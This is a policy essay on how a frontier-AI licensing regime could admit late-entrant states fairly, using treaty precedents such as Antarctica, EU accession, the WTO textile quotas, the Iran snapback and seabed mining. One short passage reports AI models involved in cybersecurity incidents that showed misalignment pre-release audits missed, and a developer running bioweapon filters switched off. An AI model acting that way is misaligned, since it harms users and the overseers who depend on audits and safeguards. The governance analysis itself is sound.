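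Of the six criteria, chip accounting comes closest to a mechanical test. Belfield proposes a registry that follows each advanced chip from factory to destruction, and thinks that reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start one. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the register. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one gap is approximately

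1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a state has 20,000 registered H100s and has secretly sold 130, enough for someone to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Although only 0.65 per cent of the chips would be missing, inspectors who checked 460 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Requiring the state to keep broken chips would let inspectors tell whether a missing chip had been sold or scrapped. Sampling would not reveal chips that were never registered. Nor would it cover chips that a developer rents abroad, a workaround the UN board also notes, so the rules would have to count rented computing power too.

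#### Safety cases and diversion

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already have to make one, and Belfield suggests that developers might do the same before a frontier training run. Assessors would examine the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Their verdict would depend on what counts as acceptably safe, and there is no agreed numerical threshold for that in AI.

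Company safety policies so far offer little basis for objective criteria. Of the published policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, eleven cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds, but a policy can mention a subject without committing the company to much. AI Lab Watch complains that Google DeepMind's framework only recommends security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent. The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

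Part of a safety case can still be made objective. A regime could require a developer to run a published set of tests, release the results to assessors and let them repeat the tests. Anyone could check whether the developer had done so. This would certify that the developer had looked for danger properly, but not that there was none.

A criterion of "no diversion" has a similar weakness, because a state would have to prove that something never happened. A state could also fail through no fault of its own. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation leaks capabilities without moving any chips or weight files, and a rule that disqualified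 a state for any leak would disqualify the United States. It would be fairer to judge a government's conduct by whether it outlaws diversion, reports cases by a deadline and prosecutes those responsible.

### Decision-making status in Antarctica

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 gives its members a path from a lower class to a higher one. Any UN member may join, but only consultative parties take part in decisions. The twelve original signatories hold consultative status permanently. Under Article IX, a later member is entitled to that status for as long as it demonstrates its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there", such as establishing a station or sending an expedition.

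The Antarctic Treaty requires a state that joins later to conduct "substantial" scientific research in Antarctica before it can become a consultative party. The treaty does not define "substantial", and the existing consultative parties decide by consensus whether an applicant has done enough. Even so, 17 of the 29 consultative parties in 2025 had qualified this way, starting with Poland in 1977. Fourteen qualified by 1990, followed by Bulgaria in 1998, Ukraine in 2004 and the Czech Republic in 2014.

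The Antarctic Treaty's existing members could be generous when it suited them. India joined the treaty in August 1983 and became a consultative party less than a month later, within two years of its first expedition. Malaysia and other developing countries were then challenging the treaty at the United Nations, which gave its members good reason to bring in a large critic. Later applicants also had to ratify the 1991 environmental protocol. This condition was new, but it was clear, and the existing parties had accepted the same duties.

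Canada and Belarus have been less successful. Belarus has built an Antarctic station, while Canada has none and conducts much of its research with other countries. The 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, reached no consensus on either country, and both were still waiting after the 2025 meeting. Russia and China reportedly opposed Canada, while Ukraine and its supporters opposed Belarus. These positions match the divisions over the war in Ukraine and wider rivalries more closely than any disagreement about polar science.

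The incumbents thus admitted states for decades under a vague criterion, despite holding a veto, while they gained from a larger membership. This offers an excluded state only limited reassurance. New consultative parties gain a voice in managing Antarctica, whereas a licence for frontier AI would give a rival a powerful technology, so the incumbents would have stronger reasons to use their veto.

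### Joining the European Union

The European Union has more detailed criteria and more at stake. At Copenhagen in 1993, its leaders agreed that a candidate needs stable democratic institutions, a functioning market economy that can withstand competition, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. They also mentioned the Union's capacity to absorb new members, which no candidate can control. The European Commission reports on each candidate's progress, but the member governments must agree unanimously to admit it, and each must ratify the accession treaty.

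In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier found that the EU's conditions for candidates in central and eastern Europe worked best when the offer of membership was credible and compliance did not threaten a government's hold on power. Countries adopted EU legislation patchily until membership became a realistic prospect, then widely. After that, domestic opposition tended to delay the changes but not prevent them. The threat of exclusion also had to be believable. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of negotiations because of its government's undemocratic conduct. Slovak voters replaced that government the next year, and the country joined in 2004 with seven other formerly communist states.

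North Macedonia shows how the same system can lose its credibility. It became a candidate in 2005, and in 2009 the Commission recommended opening negotiations. Greece blocked them because it objected to the name "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region. The country made the politically difficult decision to change its name in 2019, but France then blocked the talks because it wanted to reform the accession process first. Bulgaria vetoed them in 2020 over history and language. Negotiations formally opened in 2022, but North Macedonia could not progress further until it amended its constitution to recognise the Bulgarian minority, which it had still not done in 2025.

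Member states delayed North Macedonia's accession by adding their own demands to the Copenhagen criteria, and meeting one demand did not protect the country from the next. The 2004 enlargement suggests that states excluded from an AI regime will undertake expensive reforms if they believe the promise of admission. North Macedonia's experience suggests that detailed criteria will not be enough to maintain that belief if each existing member can add its own conditions.

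### Whether safety is too hard to measure

A leading state could reply that admitting states mechanically would be reckless, because nobody can yet measure the safety of a frontier model. There is good evidence for this. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated such severe misalignment, and called the field "unsettled science". It has also had to correct an earlier risk rating, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

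New developers also add risk even if they are as careful as the existing ones. If each developer had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, the annual chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9 per cent with five developers and 9.6 per cent with ten. The figures are invented, but adding developers would raise the overall risk whenever each one's risk was above zero, unless the newcomers made the others safer.

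These arguments show that a checklist cannot settle every application, but they do not justify letting the leading states refuse whomever they like. Anthropic would hold a licence from the first day despite its incidents, and if tests cannot prove a newcomer's model safe, they cannot prove an incumbent's safe either. Incumbents should therefore submit the same kind of safety case to the same assessors as newcomers, and any event that would suspend a newcomer's licence should suspend theirs.

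A provisional licence would address the remaining uncertainty about an applicant. A state that had met every checkable criterion could train at up to a tenth of the full limit for two years under continuous monitoring. The licence would list the events that would halt it, such as the theft of model weights or an unreported training run. If none occurred, the limit would rise. Assessors would then judge evidence from the applicant's own training.

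The argument that more developers mean more danger needs a separate remedy, because it would count against even a perfect applicant. A regime could cap the total number of frontier runs each year and divide them among all licensed states, so that a new entrant would take a share of the permitted risk without adding to it. The leading states would have to give up some of their own training for each admission, and they would probably resist. But a state that cites the danger of more developers while refusing any limit on its own developers is protecting its lead as well as the public.

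### An invented application

Velmora, a fictional middle-sized country, applies to let its one large developer train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rates used earlier, the run would occupy about 13,000 H100s for three months, and Velmora has 20,000. Its parliament has passed the required law, its regulator has halted a smaller run as an exercise, and the country has accepted every listed form of monitoring.

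Velmora meets the chip accounting criterion. Inspectors choose 460 chips at random from the register and find all of them, including three broken ones in a locked store. A hostile government could repeat the count and would get the same result.

Velmora fails the weight security criterion, SL3, when testers posing as criminals use a contractor's account to copy a dummy weight file within nine days. The failure is useful because the testers' report identifies the defect, and Velmora can fix it and retake the test in six months. Suppose the same testers also get into the systems of a company in one of the leading states. Velmora has no cause for complaint if that company receives the same six months and the same penalty for failing again, but if the company receives a private warning and carries on training, the criterion has become a barrier for newcomers.

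In its safety case, the developer shows that its latest model, trained with a tenth of the computation planned for the next one, gave novices no significant help in making a biological weapon. Two assessors accept this as grounds to train the larger model. A third argues that the larger model may gain abilities the smaller one lacked, and that the tests could miss them. All three are reasoning competently from the same evidence, so a more precise questionnaire would not resolve their disagreement.

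Under a discretionary system, any leading state could refuse Velmora by citing the third assessor. Under the rules described above, Velmora would get a provisional licence for 10²⁵ FLOP once it had repaired its security, and its developer would repeat the tests before each increase. Velmora could still ask an independent body to review the assessors' doubts. But the regime must decide in advance what happens when assessors disagree, or Velmora could pass every available test and still wait as long as North Macedonia.

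## Sunset and review clauses

A time limit would set a date by which an application must be decided, which even clear criteria do not do. The limit's value to an excluded state depends on its default rule, which determines what happens if the regime's members fail to agree or do nothing.

### Who has to act for exclusion to continue

Under a sunset clause, a restriction ends on a set date unless enough members vote to renew it, so states that want to keep others out have to gather the votes before then. Under a review clause, members must reconsider the restriction on a set date, but it stays in force unless they agree to change it. This leaves the excluded states to gather the votes. The draft ban by Scher and colleagues uses review clauses, with a review every three years.

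A staged-relaxation clause loosens a restriction in published steps, for example by raising a late entrant's training limit every year. Each step takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it.

Sunset and review clauses can look alike in a treaty. "The parties shall meet after five years to decide whether the restriction should continue" sounds like a sunset clause, but it does not settle what happens if they disagree. The leading states would then argue that the restriction continues, and they would probably get their way because they control the chips.

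### Forty members, five of them leading states

Suppose a regime has 40 members, of which five are leading states and 35 are excluded. Each rule in the table counts votes as a share of all 40, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

| Rule | If members do nothing | Votes needed to keep exclusion | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset, renewal by simple majority | Exclusion ends | 21 | 20 against renewal |
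| Sunset, renewal by two thirds | Exclusion ends | 27 | 14 against renewal |
| Sunset, renewal by two thirds, including most excluded states | Exclusion ends | 27, including 18 excluded states | 14 against renewal |
| Review, change by consensus | Exclusion continues | 1 | 40 |

If the leading states vote together, they need votes from 16 of the 35 excluded states to win renewal under a simple majority rule and 22 under a two-thirds rule. If every excluded state decided by tossing a coin, the leading states would win renewal about 75 per cent of the time under a simple majority and 9 per cent of the time under two thirds. Governments do not vote at random, however, and the leading states could offer chips or cheap models to those that supported them.

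In this example, also requiring the consent of most excluded states gives them no extra protection. Leading states have only five votes, so any 27 votes must include at least 22 from excluded states, which is well over half of them. The requirement begins to matter once the regime has admitted many newcomers. With 20 licensed members and 20 excluded states, the licensed members would need only seven excluded states to reach two thirds, while a majority of the excluded states would be eleven. The requirement therefore protects the remaining excluded states against newly licensed members that do not want more competitors.

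A larger problem is that most of the 35 excluded states may not care whether the regime is renewed. If only eight of them could ever afford a frontier training run, those eight would need six allies to block a renewal that requires a two-thirds vote. The regime could instead require the consent of most registered candidates, and let a state register only if it accepted full inspections early. The inspections would discourage governments that wanted a vote only to sell it.

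Under the consensus review, one leading state could keep all 35 out indefinitely, even if the other four wanted to admit them.

### Why states limit the length of treaties

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that many had a limited duration. She argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that governments often cannot tell when they sign how an agreement will divide the gains, and that a limited term lets them try it and renegotiate once they know more. Her main case was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had to decide its future in 1995, at the end of its original 25-year term. The more uncertain governments are about the division of gains, the more they should want a limit, and her later work on the sample supported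 this. A limit is less useful when outside events make it hard to tell how the agreement itself is working.

It is very uncertain who would gain from an AI regime, which favours a short agreement. But Koremenos's explanation assumes that renegotiation will correct a bad bargain. An excluded state loses influence while it waits, so renegotiating after five years might leave it with a worse deal than before. A time limit helps such a state only if its exclusion ends when the talks fail.

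*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke, surveys eight cases in search of suitable precedents: the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Only three had an initial term: 15 years for START, 25 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and about 14 for the naval treaty.

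The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest of these to a licensing regime, because its limits were unequal. Japan was allowed three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. A state that accepts a lower rank for a fixed period may still refuse to extend the arrangement.

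### When limits on everyone should loosen

Finke asks a different question from the one an excluded state would ask. The paper imagines that NATO's members and China have all accepted a ceiling on the computation used in training, and considers what should have to happen before they raise it. A good condition would have four properties, which Finke ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: it is met only if the parties have dealt with the dangers of advanced AI, even when companies try to manipulate it.
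2. Preservation of sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out if their views change.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell when it has been met.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked before.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
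| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. The "extraordinary events" condition lets a single state withdraw. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy because five years passing does not make AI safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the last years preparing for much larger training runs, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

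The paper therefore recommends a combination. The agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safe development. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

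### When only some states are limited

Under a ceiling that binds everyone, the leading states lose income and influence for as long as it lasts, so they have a reason to look for good conditions for lifting it and to agree on them. In a licensing regime, they would keep training while others waited, so they would lose nothing by failing to agree unless that failure ended the exclusion.

This changes the merits of Finke's conditions. Requiring "no AI-related incidents" would be perverse, because most serious incidents would involve the leading states' own models, and each one would prolong the exclusion of countries that had not caused it. Requiring progress in preparedness would make entry depend largely on research by frontier developers, which an excluded state can neither speed up nor easily check. A fixed date looks much better. Neither side can manipulate when it arrives, and it's not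 a problem if late entrants prepare for it, since the promise is meant to get them to build secure data centres and train inspectors in advance.

Finke also suggests that if unanimity seems too unlikely, the agreement of a chosen subset of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. That would be sensible if all signatories were under the same limit, but a subset made up of leading states would return the decision to the governments that gain from refusing.

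A two-year extension also hurts an excluded state more than it seems to. In the waiting model, a state promised access in five years needs a confidence of about 0.45 if late access steadily loses value. That rises to 0.63 if the state expects one extension and 0.88 if it expects two. With three, even certainty would not be enough. A regime that keeps Finke's extension should therefore allow it only once.

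### Textile quotas: a date that held

From 1974, rich countries used quotas to limit imports of textiles and clothing from poorer ones, under an arrangement that departed from the normal rules of world trade. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they agreed to phase out the quotas between 1995 and 2005, and they did so. According to the WTO, the textile agreement is its only one that was designed to end itself.

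Article 9 of the WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* ended the agreement and all its restrictions on the first day of the 121st month, and ruled out any extension. An importing country that kept its quotas after that would have been in open breach, and exporting countries could have won permission to retaliate against its other goods. Importing countries also had domestic reasons to comply, since their shops and consumers wanted cheaper clothes.

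The importers nevertheless delayed for as long as the text allowed. They had to return products to normal rules in four steps, covering 16, 17, 18 and finally 49 per cent of their 1990 import volume, but they could choose which products to return at each step. Many of the listed products had never been under quota, so the importers released those first. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that they had left about 80 per cent of the goods that were under quota until the last step. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star (2005), importing countries had insisted on a late phase-out so that their own industries could put off adjusting.

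Some developing countries did not welcome the end of the quotas. UNCTAD reported that they were concerned about losing a guaranteed share of rich markets and having to compete with more efficient exporters. China, the most efficient, had the most to gain from the promised end of the quotas, but it had to wait longer than the others. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a special safeguard that let importers restrict sudden increases in its textile exports until the end of 2008. After a surge in early 2005, the European Union and the United States each negotiated new limits with China. These limits were legal and temporary, lasting until the end of 2007 for the European Union and the end of 2008 for the United States.

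The phase-out shows why the steps in an AI regime matter as well as the final date. Suppose a late entrant's training limit starts at 10 per cent of the leading states' limit and must reach 100 per cent in the fifth year. The leading states could raise it to 18, 32 and 56 per cent in the years between, or to 11, 12 and 13. Either schedule would fulfil the promise if the last step happens. If the leading states break the promise just before that step, the late entrant is left with 56 per cent of their limit under the first schedule and 13 per cent under the second. The excluded state should also insist on steps that permit something it wants to do. Permission to train small medical models, which no one was worried about, would be like releasing products that never had a quota.

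### China's fifteen years at the WTO

China's terms of entry to the WTO contained another promise with a set date, about duties on "dumped" goods, which are sold abroad for less than at home. Investigators normally compare the export price with the exporter's domestic price. Section 15 of China's accession protocol let them use another country's prices instead if Chinese producers could not show that they operated under market conditions. Using another country's prices usually raises the duty. *China's NME status at the WTO* (Hošman, 2021) cites average American dumping margins of 154 per cent against China and 49 per cent against other countries.

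The protocol provided that subparagraph (a)(ii), which contained this permission, would expire "in any event" fifteen years after China joined. China took this to mean that everyone would have to use its domestic prices from 11 December 2016. But the opening words of subparagraph (a) also mentioned the alternative method and had no expiry date, so the effect of the expiry was as unclear the day before it happened as when China signed the protocol. A trade law blog post, *China's WTO Complaint Against U.S. NME Treatment* (2016), pointed out that the surviving text required importing WTO members to use Chinese prices if producers proved that market conditions prevailed, but left open what to do if producers did not prove this.

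Hošman finds four interpretations in the literature. China argued that the opening words could not work without the expired part, so nothing still justified the special method. Hošman labels this reading the "magical deadline". Others thought that China's status did not change automatically, that only the burden of proof had shifted, or that some right to use the method remained.

The United States and the European Union refused to change China's status automatically, and China brought complaints against both on 12 December 2016. It pursued only the European case, known as DS516. The WTO suspended that case in 2019 at China's request (Miles, 2019), and the panel's authority lapsed in July 2020 without a ruling. According to Hošman, an official close to the case said China had been about to lose most of it. The official reason for the suspension is unknown, so the outcome does not prove that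 China's reading was wrong.

A clear victory might not have helped China much anyway. In December 2017 the EU changed its law so that investigators could ignore domestic prices in any country where the state had caused "significant distortions". Although the rule formally applied to every country, in practice it worked against China. Australia had recognised China as a market economy in 2005 but continued to set aside Chinese prices in some cases by finding a "particular market situation". The stakes were modest. Hošman quotes the economist Chad Bown's view that the trade China lost was probably closer to $10 billion, or even $1 billion, than to $100 billion. Governments that worked this hard to keep a tool of trade policy would probably work harder to keep a lead in frontier AI.

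An excluded state should therefore ask for more than the expiry of a restriction. The treaty should also say which rules will apply to the state from the next day: "From 1 January 2032, the same conditions for training apply to every member, and no other rule may treat members differently because of when they were licensed." This wording would make it harder to argue that a forgotten paragraph still applied.

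### Iran's ten years

In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and six powers agreed to lift sanctions. They also promised that if Iran carried out the deal successfully, they would treat its programme like that of any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* provided for the Council to end its special measures and drop the issue from its agenda on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's "Adoption Day". Some limits on Iran's uranium enrichment would have continued for longer.

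The resolution also included a procedure for restoring the old sanctions, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the sanctions would return and the ten-year expiry would no longer apply. Five participants had permanent seats on the Council, so any one of them could in practice restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that resolution, although a veto normally serves to block new sanctions.

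France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the expiry date. They gave their reasons in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). Since 2019, they said, Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium, heavy water and centrifuges, and had restricted IAEA inspections. It had also built up a stock of highly enriched uranium for which they saw no civilian use. They said they had tried to save the deal after the United States left in 2018, and had offered in July to postpone the expiry if Iran resumed talks, met its obligations to inspectors and addressed concerns about the stockpile.

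Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave the opposite account in a letter from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). He wrote that Iran had complied fully when the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions, and that it went on complying for another year. By his account, Iran began to exceed the limits only after that, in steps it described as proportionate and reversible and believed the deal allowed as a response to others' breaches. He accused the Europeans of failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, adding sanctions of their own, and bypassing the deal's procedure for disputes. Russia and China took Iran's side, and the three countries called the European move "null and void", according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

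Much of each account is true. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed Iran's compliance before the American withdrawal, and later verified that Iran had exceeded the limits. The dispute is about whether the American breach excused Iran's, and the snapback clause did not require anyone to settle that. As Britain's representative argued before the Council, a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be serious non-performance.

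On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a proposal to extend the deal failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The UN's political chief, DiCarlo, told the Council that the sanctions had applied again from 27 September, three weeks before they would have ended for good (*USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*, 2025). Iran maintains that everything expired on 18 October as planned.

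Governments have still not settled which rules apply. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described the deadlock in September 2026. That month, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring the sanctions on Iran (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). By October, the United States was seeking a new monitoring body instead (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

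The approaching date probably helped cause the crisis. The Europeans would have lost the power to restore UN sanctions on 18 October, so they had to use it or give it up. Leading states in an AI regime would face the same choice if they could cancel a late entrant's path by alleging a breach. They would have the most reason to do so in the last few months, after the applicant had waited for years. A regime could reduce this danger by requiring states to file complaints within six months of discovering a violation, and by keeping the schedule running until someone other than the accuser confirmed the breach.

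The same resolution contained a default that favoured Iran. When a state wanted to supply certain nuclear goods and the deal's joint commission recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days, so a leading state with a veto could not block a sale merely by preventing a decision. An AI regime could apply the same rule to a late entrant's licence once inspectors had recommended approval.

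### Whether a fixed date is dangerous

The main argument against a sunset clause is that nobody can know years in advance whether the expiry date will be safe. It might come just after a new kind of model has helped terrorists, or during a war between two members. New START's limits, for example, lapsed at a time of hostility between the United States and Russia.

New START's end date applied to the safety limit itself. An AI regime could instead set an end date only for the unequal treatment of states. The common rules on security, testing and the size of training runs would have no end date, and members could tighten them at any time. On the sunset date, an excluded state would gain the right to have its licence application judged by those rules, but it would still have to meet them. If members then thought any new frontier training was too dangerous, they could lower the limit on training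 runs for every state, including the leading ones.

A leading state that wanted to lower the ceiling only for newcomers would have to explain why the same model was more dangerous when a newcomer had it. Sometimes it could, for instance if the newcomer had poor security, but the common rules would already exclude that newcomer.

Rules that apply to every state can still favor the leading ones. Just before the date, the leading states could demand the highest level of weight security, knowing that only their own developers were close to reaching it, much as the EU replaced a rule about China with one about distortions. The treaty could discourage this by making any rule adopted in the last two years before the date apply to existing developers at once, with no exemption for training already under way. A common ceiling on training compute would also leave the leading states with the best models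 they had trained before it, but that advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, a newcomer training at a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 in just under six years.

The leading states might also try to get around the sunset date by never setting up the body that examines applications. Finke's proposal depends on this body, which does not yet exist, and a government can delay it by withholding money or failing to appoint anyone. If the exclusion then ended with no inspectors in place, newcomers could train without supervision, but if it continued, the leading states would have gained from their own delay. A better default would be to suspend all new training above the threshold, in every member state, until the body was ready to work. The leading states would have the most training to suspend, so they would have good reason to fund the inspectors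 on time.

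## Independent adjudication of applications

Even with clear criteria and a fixed date, an adjudicating body (a panel, agency or court) must decide whether a particular state has qualified. If the leading states control this body, they can keep an applicant out by disputing the evidence, without changing the criteria or the date. The evidence on how to prevent this comes from older treaties on seabed mining, nuclear fuel and trade.

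### Four tasks to keep apart

Adjudicating an application involves finding the facts, applying the criteria, deciding whether to admit the applicant, and hearing any appeal. In the fictional case of Velmora, inspectors would count the country's chips and assessors would judge its safety case. The regime's members would then vote on admission, and Velmora could ask a court to review a refusal.

If one council both inspected applicants and voted on them, a government that feared a new competitor could dispute an applicant's chip count instead of admitting its motive. That would be harder if inspectors had already published the count. Governments will probably insist on a vote, because few would let engineers alone decide who may train a frontier model. If the vote is separate from the inspection and comes last, everyone can see which governments rejected an applicant that had met the criteria.

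### What independence requires

Adjudicators who need reappointment have a reason to please the governments that control it. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the WTO's Appellate Body, citing rulings he had taken part in. Appointing adjudicators for a single long term would remove that pressure.

States can also disable a court by not appointing judges. To prevent this in arbitration, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea choose a government's arbitrators if the government does not. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, so the president appointed four of the five arbitrators and the case went ahead. China rejected the ruling, which shows that a good appointment rule can produce a judgment but can't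 make a state obey it.

Governments can also influence a licensing body through its funding. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor, relies on members' contributions until it has enough income of its own. During that time, its five largest contributors have seats on its Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus, so any of them can hold up a budget recommendation. An AI licensing body would be less exposed to this pressure if it had several years' funding before it received its first application.

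Adjudicators need access to both sides' evidence, and the applicant needs to know the case against it in time to answer. Written reasons let an appeal court check whether a decision rested on the published criteria. Deadlines matter because governments can block an application by delaying it, without having to defend a refusal.

### How a company qualifies to explore the seabed

The seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction holds nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention calls these resources the common heritage of mankind. As with frontier AI, a few countries had the necessary technology, and many others wanted a guaranteed chance to take part later.

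A company needs a member state to sponsor its application. It must show that it has the money and technical ability for the work, have performed properly under any earlier contract, and accept the Authority's control. The treaty comes close to entitling applicants to approval, because the Authority must approve plans that meet its requirements, apart from listed exceptions such as an overlap with someone else's area.

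Companies that were already exploring had an easier test, which was clear but not open to newcomers. The agreement that revised the treaty let certain early explorers prove their financial and technical ability with a certificate from their sponsoring state (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994, unofficial text). The certificate had to confirm that the company had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, including a tenth of that sum on the area it wanted.

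The International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews each application. The Authority's consolidated treaty text (2025) provides for 15 members, though the Authority's Council may add more. Governments nominate the experts, and the Council elects them for five years and can re-elect them once. Members may have no financial interest in seabed mining, and they must keep industrial secrets even after they leave. They must make their recommendations on applications "solely on the grounds stated in Annex III", which contains the conditions for applicants.

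These rules protect applicants better from biased experts than from government pressure. The treaty forbids the Authority's staff to take instructions from any government but contains no equivalent rule for commission members. The Council may also give the commission guidelines and directives.

### A recommendation that stands unless the Council rejects it

The Council has 36 members. If the commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that also includes a majority in each of its four voting chambers. Three chambers have four members each and represent large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters from mines on land. The fourth contains the developing states that hold the Council's other seats. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

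If all 36 members vote, the experts' recommendation determines whether a plan's opponents or its supporters need 24 votes. Opponents of a recommended plan need 24, including three of the four in each small chamber, so two investing states can save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject. Without a favourable recommendation, supporters need the 24 votes, and three members of one small chamber can block the plan.

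Under the 1982 text, which was even more generous to applicants, the Council could reject a recommended plan only if every member agreed, not counting the states behind the application. An AI regime could use the later rule but give late entrants their own chamber, so that the leading states could not reject a recommended applicant unless most late entrants agreed. It should also limit extensions of the decision deadline, because the seabed Council may allow itself more than 60 days.

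The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts under this procedure, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The campaign group also says that more than 40 governments oppose mining itself until scientists know more about the environmental risks.

The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, although the 1994 agreement included a deadline meant to prevent this kind of delay. Once a state asks for rules on behalf of a company that intends to mine, the Council has two years to adopt them. If it fails and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan. The Pacific state of Nauru made such a request in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023, and governments disagreed about whether the quoted phrase required the Council to approve an application or only to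 consider it. No application was pending, so nobody had to settle the question. The Authority put off the rules again in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The 60-day rule is a better model because it specifies what happens when the Council does nothing.

### Areas reserved for developing states

An ordinary applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing states or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which part it will keep.

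The reserve gives late entrants something specific before they are ready to use it. An AI regime could similarly set aside a share of the permitted frontier training runs each year, or of the chips that suppliers produce. Nodules can be left on the ocean floor for decades, but chips become obsolete, so the regime would have to reserve a share of each new generation.

Reserving seabed areas for developing countries has not always worked as its supporters hoped. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. hold contracts in reserved areas and are sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The sponsoring states can earn income from the contracts, while the parent company has the expertise and can take it elsewhere. If an AI licence reserved for a small country went to the local subsidiary of a leading developer, the country would gain little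 independence.

### A court that reviews procedure

A company whose application fails can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court of eleven judges. The 21 judges of ITLOS choose these eleven from among themselves, so the Authority has no say in the selection. The Chamber cannot replace the Authority's judgement with its own on matters the treaty leaves to the Authority's discretion.

For three decades, no state or company brought a dispute against another party there. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the cases that NORI and TOML filed against the Authority in June 2026 as the first. The Authority had opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations after the two companies' parent sought mining permits from the United States.

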